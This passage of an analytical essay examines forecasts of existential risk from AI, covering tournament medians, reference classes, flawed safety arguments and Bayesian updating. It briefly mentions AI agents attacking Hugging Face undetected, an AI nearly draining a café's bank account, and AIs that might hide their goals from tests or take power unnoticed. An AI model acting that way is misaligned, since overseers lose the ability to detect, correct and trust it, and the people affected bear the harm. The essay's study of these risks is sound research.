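The comparison is less exact because the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the survey question was about human extinction given AGI and named no cause. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the median superforecaster in the tournament gave 1%, the same as the survey's figure assuming AGI. Many superforecasters probably took the survey question to be about AI, but if they read it literally, their answers might mean they thought AGI made no difference to humanity's chances. The figures are consistent under either reading. If only 0.4 percentage points of the 1% come from AI, AGI by 2070 contributes about 0.05 points, and the risk in other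 futures is about 0.2%.

### Where the figures do not fit

The organisers themselves reported several inconsistencies. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.8% that world output would, in some year up to 2070, exceed that of every earlier year by more than 15%. They gave the same event only 3% by 2100, although that period includes the years to 2070. The 23 AI experts were even less consistent, giving 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100.

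The matching sample sizes suggest that the same people answered both questions. If they did, some of them must have contradicted themselves, because medians alone cannot produce this reversal. If everyone had given the later date at least as high a figure as the earlier one, its median would also have been at least as high. The wording may have led to the contradiction, because the question for 2070 presented the growth as a definition of "transformative AI" while the one for 2100 asked only about growth. Readers who had powerful AI in mind may have found rapid growth easier to imagine.

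Forecasters' answers about AGI itself also fit together poorly. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years (by 2072). Among experts of all kinds, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can hardly explain these gaps. Perhaps people reported a general impression when asked whether they agreed, but thought about the demanding definition of AGI when asked for a percentage.

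The gap between the two measures of AGI is also large. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050, and 74.8% by 2100. Linear interpolation gives about 42% by 2070, compared with 13% for economic AGI. A forecaster could hold both figures by expecting Bostrom to recognise AGI long before it can replace most workers cheaply, but would have to expect such a delay in about two thirds of the futures where he recognises it by 2070. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises for Good Judgment gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070, which is much closer to the 42% than to the 13%.

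Mixing these measures can make consistent forecasts appear to contradict each other. Multiplying the 74.8% chance of AGI by the 1% conditional risk gives 0.75%, about twice the superforecasters' overall figure for the same year. But the 1% assumes economic AGI by 2070. Under that definition, the conditional risk can be at most 0.225 divided by 13, or about 1.7%, and the stated 1% is well below that limit.

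The widest gap is between the superforecasters' direct forecast and one derived from their other predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the organisers put superforecasters' predictions about computing costs, spending and algorithms into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. It gave a probability of about 35% by 2070, while the superforecasters' direct answer was 3.75%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the model also relies on Cotra's own estimate of how much computation is needed, which the superforecasters never endorsed.

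### Why dividing medians can mislead

Even if every forecaster is consistent, dividing one group median by another can give a number that matches no individual's forecast. Suppose three people make the following forecasts, and futures without AGI carry no risk.

| Forecaster | Chance of AGI | Risk given AGI | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Ben | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Clara | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
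| Median | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |

Dividing the median overall risk by the median chance of AGI gives 0.2%, but the median conditional risk is 1%, five times as high. The two medians in the division come from different forecasters. The overall risk is Clara's, and it is low because she thinks AGI unlikely. The division pairs it with the higher chance of AGI given by Ben, who thinks AGI dangerous.

Ordinary averages avoid the inconsistency. The average overall risk is 1.73% and the average chance of AGI is 50%, so the conditional risk is about 3.5%. A person would reach the same figure by giving all three forecasters equal weight and then assuming AGI. But nearly all of that risk comes from Ben's forecast, so one extreme forecast can determine the result.

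A better summary would calculate each person's ceiling and then take the median. The organisers have published the raw data, so anyone can do this for the thirty or so superforecasters who answered both questions. Until someone does, the 0.5% ceiling shows what a person with both median figures would have to believe, not what the typical superforecaster believed. The successful check is limited in the same way, because one person could coherently hold the figures 0.225%, 13% and 1%, but the individuals behind them may not have been coherent.

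The tournament's forecasts were much more spread out than those of the imaginary trio. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted 163 forecasts of extinction from AI into yearly risks. Converted back to risks over the whole period to 2100, the middle 90% of non-zero forecasts range from about one in a million to about 37%. The ordinary average of the yearly risks is 22 times their geometric mean, so the choice of average can matter more than the difference between superforecasters and experts.

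The median also depends on who answers. It was 0.38% for the original 88 superforecasters but 0.225% for the 78 of them who completed the later survey. According to a passage from the tournament report quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten, superforecasters went from 0.38% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. But the 0.38% comes from all 88 and the 1% from only the 78. For the same 78 people, the median rose from 0.225% to 1%, which is more than fourfold instead of less than threefold.

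### How people state very small probabilities

Seven of the 163 participants put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and six of the seven were superforecasters. Anyone who gives that forecast must also give a conditional risk of zero, unless they are certain that AGI won't arrive. Grilo supposes they meant that the risk was astronomically low. But an answer of zero doesn't show whether someone meant one in a million or one in a trillion, and someone who enters 0.1% may have an equally vague idea of what that figure means.

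The way a question is asked can greatly change the public's estimates of a risk. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. The organisers then asked again, this time requesting an answer in the form "1 in X" and listing the probabilities of ten events, such as a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2) and dying from lightning (1 in 300,000). The new median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

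This experiment doesn't show whether the examples or the "1 in X" format caused the fall, because the organisers changed both together. The lower number is also not necessarily the better one. Rodriguez and Harris report Karger's account of a follow-up without the least likely examples, in which several people chose the lowest number on the new list. They may have only meant "extremely unlikely". On the other hand, a percentage format may push people towards 1% or 2% because those already look small.

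Examples can also make a low estimate more accurate by raising it. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the US would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure, which Karger gave as roughly one in 50,000. This is one person answering one question, but it shows how researchers can use events with known frequencies to study small probabilities.

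As of September 2024, the organisers had not repeated the public experiment with superforecasters or experts. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the effect on these groups to be smaller, because superforecasters have more practice with probabilities and most of the experts had already thought about the risks. That seems reasonable, but an effect a thousandth as large would still change an estimate 600-fold. A superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is therefore evidence that she thinks extinction is improbable, but weaker evidence that the risk is closer to one in 300 than to one in 3,000.

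The usual training in forecasting may not help much. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower scores are better. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a true probability of 10%. A forecast of zero treats the event as impossible, yet its expected score is 0.1, slightly better than the 0.1125 expected for a forecast of 25%.

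The problem is worse for rarer events. If the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 0.01% scores almost the same as a forecast of 2%, although the first is off by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of two. People can get excellent scores on short-range questions without learning to tell such small probabilities apart.

Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle the matter either. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 3% gives humanity a 97% chance of survival, and one who puts it at 0.4% gives a 99.6% chance. Survival would therefore favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03.

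### Scott Alexander's attempt to find the disagreement

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to work out in 2023 why superforecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI were so far below his own 33%. He divided the outcome into three steps: people build human-level AI by 2100, the AI wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. He acknowledged that the last two are hard to separate, since an AI can be hostile and still too weak to do much harm.

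He put the first step at about 80%, based on the tournament's answers to the Bostrom question. He had no tournament data after that, because the tournament didn't include a question about superintelligence, so he used forecasts from the Metaculus website and admitted that he had to fudge a lot of things. He guessed from these forecasts that superforecasters would give superintelligence a 50% chance if AGI arrives.

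On those figures, the chance of superintelligence by 2100 is 40%. Alexander thought this lower chance could explain why superforecasters expected fewer AI catastrophes than Metaculus users did, even if they were no more optimistic about alignment, but it couldn't explain their much lower figure for extinction. He inferred that they expected an AI disaster to leave survivors, perhaps because people would win a war against AI or because AI would help terrorists but couldn't cause extinction on its own.

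Alexander's explanation assumes that superforecasters reason about AGI much as Metaculus users do, and the 50% is a guess about people who never answered the question. The 80% is also uncertain, because it comes from about thirty superforecasters and relies on a definition that depends on Bostrom's judgement. If Alexander had started from the survey's 13% for economic AGI by 2070, he would have found much of the doubt about AI's power at the first step.

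Peter McCluskey's account is further evidence that such doubt matters. McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried than most, guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become. He reported that many of his fellow superforecasters suspected recent progress was another round of hype.

But the survey gives a reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation. When superforecasters had to assume economic growth above 15% in some year up to 2070, they still gave extinction by 2100 only a 1% chance, and AI experts gave it 3%. Growth that fast would be unprecedented in modern history, so people who assume it have already accepted enormous economic change. They could still doubt that AI would be the cause, or that an AI able to transform the economy could also defeat humanity. The survey didn't ask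 how likely extinction would be given superintelligence, which is the figure Alexander needed.

Later results suggest that the superforecasters did underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's short-range forecasts with what happened. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and AI experts had given 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts.

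These misses are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' 13% for AGI by 2070, but a higher figure would still leave their estimate of extinction risk low. If they raised it to 50% and kept their other figures, their overall risk by 2100 would rise from 0.225% to about 0.55%. Even if they were certain of AGI by 2070, the overall risk would be only 1%.

The tournament's track record so far is little help in judging whether that 1% is right. Over all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate in the experts' own fields. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so choosing those with the best short-range scores would not settle which estimate of conditional risk to believe.

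## Whether near-certainty of a good outcome can be justified

Forecasters' scores on the tournament's short-range questions did not show whose estimate of the conditional risk to trust, so a forecaster who puts that risk at 1% or 0.1% has to justify it in some other way. Critics often object that nobody can know enough about a technology that doesn't exist yet to be 99% sure it will go well.

### How bold a low figure is

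Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in an online discussion of Carlsmith's 5% estimate that a 5% chance of disaster is as extreme as a 95% chance, because both are very confident predictions. He also asked what further evidence people would expect to see if AGI were likely to end in catastrophe. If the world would look much as it does now even then, the absence of further evidence is no reason to feel safe.

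Bensinger suspected that some people also lower their figures because they worry about looking like crackpots. In his account, they start out believing the risk is 25% or 70%, then find reasons to say something between 1% and 10%. He didn't claim to know whether Carlsmith had done this.

He is right that 5% and 95% imply the same odds, 19 to 1, in opposite directions, but one figure can need much more evidence than the other. Another commenter pointed out that people building an AI that permanently disempowers them is a specific event, and most events that specific never happen. People take this one seriously because of a particular argument, so its probability depends on how likely that argument is to be right.

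Bensinger conceded that a claim with many unlikely parts can deserve a low probability. His example was an urn with balls of seventeen colours. If the colours are equally common, a person can be 94% sure the next ball won't be magenta while knowing almost nothing else about the urn.

The example of the coloured balls supports a low estimate only if catastrophe is one colour among many. Bensinger thinks most of the possible outcomes are catastrophes. He put the risk above 95% if the first AIs to match top scientists in two unrelated hard sciences are about as opaque as GPT-3 was, and if nothing has transformed world politics by then. He considered both conditions likely.

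Carlsmith replied that his 5% could be too low or too high, but that he didn't find it strange to be confident that one particular thing won't disempower all of humanity. He wanted to look at the specific evidence for and against it. He would raise his estimate if his reasons for optimism turned out to be weaker than he thought, for example if training failed to remove power-seeking or early warnings never came. He would also raise it if a body of experts as established as climate scientists, using models of similar quality, agreed on a much higher figure.

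He answered Bensinger's question about evidence with the example of an imaginary forecaster called Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. The world may look exactly the same beforehand whether Bob's next prediction is right or wrong, but his record still makes it sensible to doubt him. A good method can therefore give a low probability to something that then happens.

One commenter described what a doomed world might look like. Nuclear war would have broken out some time after the Second World War, aeroplanes would crash much more often, trade unions would never have worked, and people would pursue money and power far more single-mindedly. The real world has done better, which is some evidence that people can cooperate and learn from accidents. But it is weak evidence about AGI, because people who handle ordinary dangers well could still fail to handle something more capable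 than they are.

### Success by default and failure by default

Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher, thinks disputes like this one are more about what happens when people make mistakes than about confidence. Modern aviation succeeds by default, because a crash usually requires several things to go wrong at once, such as bad weather, a radio failure and a pilot who skips a checklist. New software fails by default, because even after a programmer fixes one bug, another is enough to crash the program.

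A forecaster who knows how likely each safeguard is to work can't tell whether to be optimistic without knowing how many of them must work. Suppose three safeguards each have an independent 50% chance of working. If disaster requires all three to fail, its probability is 12.5%. If safety requires all three to work, the probability of disaster is 87.5%.

Langosco uses this distinction against people who say that a high risk estimate must be overconfident because the future is hard to predict. If a company's head of security thinks its system is insecure, telling her that she doesn't fully understand it and might be wrong should not reassure her, since most of what she has missed will probably make it less secure. But he accepts that uncertainty can lower a very high estimate if someone can explain how a surprise would help. In his example, a person whose reasoning gives 99% might settle on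 90%, because regulation could delay AGI by ten years or researchers could learn to understand neural networks sooner than expected.

According to Langosco, fields where failure is the default are either new or contain a competent adversary. AGI would be new, and a misaligned AGI would be a competent adversary, so simply assuming success seems hard to justify. But most software works eventually, because programmers get many attempts. Aviation also became safe through decades of engineering, during which crashes killed the people on board but did not threaten humanity. A forecaster who compares AGI to aviation therefore needs to believe that humanity can survive AGI's early failures and learn from them.

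### Choosing a reference class

If the arguments don't settle which kind of field AGI belongs to, a forecaster can start from a set of comparable past cases, called a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have accidents.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a record into a probability. It adds one to the number of past catastrophes and divides by the number of cases plus two, so the result is above zero even if there have been no catastrophes. The table applies the rule to four classes, with invented round numbers for the first three.

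| Reference class | Catastrophes so far | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the end of the world | 0 of 500 | 0.2% |
| Important new technologies | 0 of 100 | 1% |
| Technologies as far-reaching as electricity | 0 of 10 | 8% |
| Other human species that met *Homo sapiens* (counting four) | 4 of 4 | 83% |

The two rows about technology differ only in how similar to AGI a technology must be to count. To get a starting probability of 0.13%, the ceiling that the sceptics' figures implied, a forecaster would need about 770 comparable technologies, none of which had caused an existential catastrophe.

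None of these classes is clearly the right one. Past technologies didn't pursue their own goals or resist correction. Predictions of doom have come from prophets as well as physicists, and some may have failed because people acted on the warning. The other human species disappeared, but it's uncertain how much our ancestors contributed. Evolution also shaped those ancestors to compete for food and land, whereas developers can at least try to train AIs for something else.

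In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude that no suitable reference class exists. They accept that forecasters can find useful classes even for unusual political events. For example, the psychologist Philip Tetlock suggested treating Greece's possible exit from the eurozone as a failed negotiation, a state leaving an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution or deadly accidents about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

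A forecaster can still use the classes to check what a very low figure assumes. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the displaced species are the right comparison, that class alone adds 0.83 percentage points to her starting probability. To stay at 0.13%, she would have to give that comparison less than a 0.16% chance of being right, even if the other classes added no risk.

She may have evidence that moves her from her starting point. To get from 1% to 0.13%, she needs evidence that is nearly eight times as likely to appear if AGI will go well as if it will end in catastrophe. Good behaviour by today's AIs might not be strong enough evidence, since a misaligned AI could also behave well for a while.

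People also disagree about whether to start from precedent. In one set of forecasts, superforecasters' median estimate was a 0.35% chance that world energy consumption would double within a single year before 2045. They noted how rare such growth has been and how hard it would be to build the power plants. A critic put the chance closer to 50%, because he started from what self-replicating robots in space could physically achieve.

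### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A forecaster might instead rely on a specific argument that AGI will be safe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of catastrophe only if it is sound. Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening when the report is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

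To apply the test to AI, assume that AGI arrives, and write S for "the safety argument is sound" and X for an existential catastrophe. Then:

P(X) = P(S) · P(X|S) + P(not S) · P(X|not S)

The second product is the risk from a mistaken argument. If the argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, and the risk would then be 10%, this product is 5% × 10% = 0.5%. The conditional risk is therefore at least 0.5%, even if the risk would be zero with a sound argument.

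The highest chance of the argument failing that the claim allows is the claimed risk divided by the risk if the argument fails. For example, if those risks are 0.13% and 10%, the argument can have at most a 1.3% chance of failing. The table gives this limit for other figures, ignoring any risk that remains if the argument is sound.

| Claimed conditional risk | Limit if the risk without the argument is 50% | If it is 10% | If it is 1% |
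|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 2.5% | 12.5% | No limit |
| 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.13% | 0.26% | 1.3% | 13% |

An error rate below 1.3% is hard to achieve even in science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious error is probably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospitals get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on them.

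Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three kinds: a mistake in the calculation, a model that leaves out something important, and a false theory behind the model. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored the reactions of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20–40 million years from sound calculations about heat, but nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay adds heat.

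A safety argument about AGI can fail in the same ways. Its author might multiply the probabilities of its steps incorrectly, overlook the possibility that people misuse an obedient AI, or hold a false theory about what training does to a network's goals. A false theory seems the most likely of these errors, since no one has a well-tested theory of how an AGI's goals form. Giving the three errors a combined chance of only 1.3% looks overconfident for any single argument now available.

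Physicists faced a similar problem when critics worried that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from a form of "strange matter" at less than two in a billion for each year a collider at Brookhaven operated. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere.

The argument did turn out to have a gap. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies after billions of years of natural particle collisions. But people can exist only on a planet that has survived, so they would observe this even if most planets had been destroyed. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed the gap and corrected the calculation. (The corrected risk was even lower.)

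The record of failed doom predictions has the same weakness, because nobody would be alive to look back on a correct prediction of extinction. The weakness is much smaller for disasters with survivors, since people would know if earlier technologies had often killed a tenth of humanity.

### Objections to the test

Uncertainty about an argument can in principle lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. But if the argument puts the risk near zero, almost any other answer is higher, so uncertainty will usually raise the estimate. For the same reason, it lowers an estimate near 100%, as in Langosco's example.

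Another objection is that every argument has some chance of being flawed, so the test would rule out very low figures. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument can support the conclusion if the first is flawed. A 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used this approach to assess the danger of black holes. It argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate, that those that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and that if uncharged ones could destroy the Earth, natural collisions would already have destroyed many dense stars.

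The same approach could in principle support near-certainty of a good outcome from AGI. If two independent safety arguments each have a 5% chance of being unsound, there is a 0.25% chance that both are. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% in that case, the overall risk is 0.025%, well below 0.13%. But it is hard to find arguments that don't share an assumption. If both arguments rely on testing, and there is a 2% chance that AIs can hide their goals from every test, the same 10% risk means that this possibility alone adds 0.2%.

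The test can also seem to justify fear of anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two dangers cancel out. That is enough for deciding whether to drop the pencil, but a forecaster has to give a probability. Her better answer is that the risk would be tiny even if she had no argument for safety.

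A sceptic about AI can answer in the same way. If he thinks AGI would carry only a 1% risk even if every known safety argument failed, a 0.13% estimate leaves room for a 13% chance that they do fail. He then has to justify the 1%, and the reference classes show how much his choice of justification matters. The comparison with a pencil is unfair to people who worry about AI, because they can describe how a capable system with bad goals might take power without its developers noticing in time.

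The reverse calculation is often more natural for sceptics, who may doubt the argument for danger more than they trust any argument for safety. Suppose a sceptic gives the argument for danger a 5% chance of being right, and thinks the risk is 20% if it is right and zero if it isn't. Her conditional risk is then 1%. To get down to 0.13%, she would have to give the argument at most a 0.65% chance. Giving a speculative argument a 5% chance is reasonable, but to justify 0.65% she would need something close to a refutation.

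Ord and colleagues also apply the test to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that people should take safety reports at face value, the one in a billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million. The correction is less robust for AI, where the original figures are larger. Suppose a sound argument gives a conditional risk of 0.1%, which the test raises to about 0.6%. If there is a 90% chance that the test is mistaken, the risk rises to only about 0.15%. A sceptic who strongly doubts the method can nearly ignore the correction, though she would need to explain what is wrong with the basic rule of probability behind it.

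*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the 2008 black-hole analysis, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. A figure like that can be the correct output of a model, but it can't sensibly be a person's credence, because the chance that the model is wrong is far higher.

### Whether the figures mean anything

No model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong, so the correction for a flawed argument is always a judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor use this point to question the whole practice of estimating existential risk from AI. They describe three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it:

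- Past cases, which require a suitable reference class.
- Deduction from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.
- The forecaster's own judgement, which others might trust because of a good record.

They argue that a good forecasting record can't justify the judgement about existential risk either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%. With the Brier score, it would take roughly a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would come out ahead. With a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, it would still take about a hundred million. No realistic record could therefore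 show whether someone who says 0.1% is better at judging rare events than someone who says 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of existential risk from AI are too high. People who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to study it, and a high estimate can be a sign of loyalty among people who work on AI safety. Forecasters who are unsure also have a reason to choose the top of their range if they are scored logarithmically, because the penalty is infinite when something they called impossible happens. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think people who want restrictive policies bear the burden of proof.

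That may be a fair rule for governments, but it doesn't help a forecaster decide what to believe. Bensinger's claim that some people lower their figures to sound respectable is as plausible as the claim that others raise them to fit in. If the evidence can't support 10%, it can't support 0.1% either, because 0.1% is also a precise claim about the same unknown future. Aryeh Englander made a similar point in reply to the essay, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk if the uncertainty is as great as they say.

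Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that using probabilities makes people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress. This is a good defence of forecasts about the next few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also consider useful, but it is weaker for forecasts about extinction, which no one will be able to check in time.

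A range of figures can be more informative than a single figure. Suppose two forecasters both put the conditional risk at 1%. The first thinks it is about 1% whatever further research finds. The second thinks there is a 90% chance that research would show the risk to be 0.01% and a 10% chance that it would show 10%. They should accept the same bets today, but the second could learn much more from further research, and a range would show this difference.

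A wide range of uncertainty doesn't help to justify near-certainty of a good outcome. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the contest essay with the 1.6% headline figure, that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. But as the essay's critics replied, a person's present credence is still the mean, and the high end of a range usually dominates it. For the second forecaster, the 10% chance of a high risk contributes 1 percentage point to the mean, while the 90% chance of a low risk contributes less than 0.01. Someone who thinks the risk might really be 10% can have an average of 0.13% only if she gives that possibility a chance of 1.3% or less.

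### The record of long-range forecasts

There is little direct evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that the best test would be planned experiments, which take at least ten years to produce results. Old forecasts are a poor substitute because many are too vague to score, and writers on the subject tend to pick a few that look brilliant or failed badly, depending on what they want to show.

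*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few systematic tests of long-range forecasting. It scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat other well-educated forecasters on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy declined with time, and faster on topics where specialists had no initial advantage.

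These results are encouraging for long-range forecasting, but they don't cover probabilities as low as 0.13%. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing outcomes with a frequency of at least 5% over 25 years, which is nearly forty times higher. They also acknowledge that their samples were small and that the forecasters had little time to think.

The same paper describes how people often underestimate long-range risks by averaging the yearly figures. A constant, independent risk of 1% each year adds up to 63.4% over a century, but people often answer 1%. A forecaster can use the same arithmetic to check a low estimate of conditional risk. Over the fifty years after AGI arrives, a yearly risk of one in a thousand would add up to 4.9%. A total of 1.25% requires an average yearly risk of about one in 4,000, and a total of 0.13% requires about one in 38,000. The risk may well fall quickly once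 people learn to manage AGI, but the risk in the first few years would still have to be low enough to keep the total within the forecaster's estimate.

Most of the AI forecasts that researchers can already score are about capability. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI later achieved on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and 2.3% to gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad. Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about one in 32,000. That figure greatly overstates how surprising the results were, because they were not independent, and a single mistake about the general pace of progress could explain all of them.

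Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests by more than any other group. Machine learning researchers had corrected much of their error by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

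Forecasters don't always err towards too little change. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about green technology. For example, only 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide were captured from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This supports a general preference for low probabilities, but always predicting no change would score just as well in the years before a catastrophe.

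People who are more worried about AI have a better recent record of forecasting its capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 forecasters, three quarters of whom gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecast for the best AI score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were less accurate about the effects of AI outside such tests. They expected three leading companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger from "medium" to "high", which it did. But they expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem to be more than three times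 what polls found.

Superforecasters have since become more open to large effects. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their average forecast of AI's importance by 2040 from 7.5 to 7.9 on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8. They may still underestimate how fast AI is improving. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was that AI would complete 3.5-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, and METR had already reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

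These results do not directly test forecasts that AGI will go well, since a person can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will keep control of it. But the sceptics' 0.12% probability of existential catastrophe depended partly on their expectation that AI would take centuries to become dominant. To that extent, it relies on the kind of forecast that superforecasters have so far got wrong most often. They have underestimated how fast AI would improve, and faster improvement would make the danger come sooner.

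## What each option implies for evidence and action

Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, and this should trouble some people with a low estimate of the risk much more than others. Suppose three forecasters all put the overall risk by 2100 at 1%, but for different reasons. The table gives invented figures for each forecaster's probability of AGI, of AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, and of existential catastrophe if that displacement happens, all by 2100. For simplicity, the risk is zero if AI doesn't displace humans.

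| What the forecaster relies on | AGI | Displacement, given AGI | Catastrophe, given displacement | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is unlikely | 8% | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| AI will go well | 80% | 50% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Displacement comes long after AGI | 80% | 5% | 25% | 1% |

The next table shows what happens to each forecaster's overall risk if news changes one of these probabilities and leaves the others alone.

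| What the forecaster relies on | AGI rises to 90% | Displacement rises to 90% | Catastrophe rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is unlikely | 11% | 1.8% | 2% |
| AI will go well | 1.1% | 1.8% | 20% |
| Displacement comes long after AGI | 1.1% | 18% | 2% |

Each forecaster has one assumption that keeps her estimate low, and evidence about that assumption can raise her estimate more than tenfold. Evidence about her other assumptions at most doubles it.

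### The news that matters to each forecaster

Someone who relies on AGI being unlikely should watch capability results, especially on the steps she considers hardest. If she doubts that AI can learn on the job, she should raise her estimate of AGI's probability a lot if an AI learns a trade over several months at a cost close to a human wage, but very little if one sets another record on a mathematics test.

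Someone who expects AI to go well has already taken very capable systems into account, so she should watch for AIs that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and for how companies and governments handle them. The attack on Hugging Face gave her both kinds of evidence. OpenAI was slow to trace the attack to its own agents, which is evidence against her belief that people will notice failures in time. It later paused training, which is weak evidence for her belief that they will respond.

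A forecaster who relies on a long delay should ask how fast AI is gaining control over money, machines and decisions. She might track how many firms let AIs hire staff or choose suppliers without approval, and whether people can still reverse those choices. An AI nearly emptied a Stockholm café's bank account, which supports her view for now.

The same news can also lead people to change their risk estimates in opposite directions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the 22 participants in their 2023 study how their estimates of existential risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten would raise them, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that AI had become dangerously powerful, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI.

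### How much evidence a large change takes

Bayes' rule gives the size of evidence that a change of mind requires. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI will end in catastrophe than if it won't. A conditional risk of 0.13% means odds of about 1 to 768, and a risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Raising the risk from the first figure to the second takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 768 / 9, or about 85. The table gives the ratio for other changes.

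| Starting conditional risk | To reach 1% | To reach 10% | To reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 7.8 | 85 | 768 |
| 1.25% | already higher | 8.8 | 79 |
| 5% | already higher | 2.1 | 19 |

Few single events are 85 times more likely if AGI will end in catastrophe than if it will go well. Suppose an attack by AI agents has a 90% chance of happening at some point in the first case and a 45% chance in the second, because even a safe path to AGI probably includes some serious accidents. The attack is twice as likely in the first case, so it would raise a risk of 0.13% only to 0.26%. It would take seven such pieces of evidence to pass 10%.

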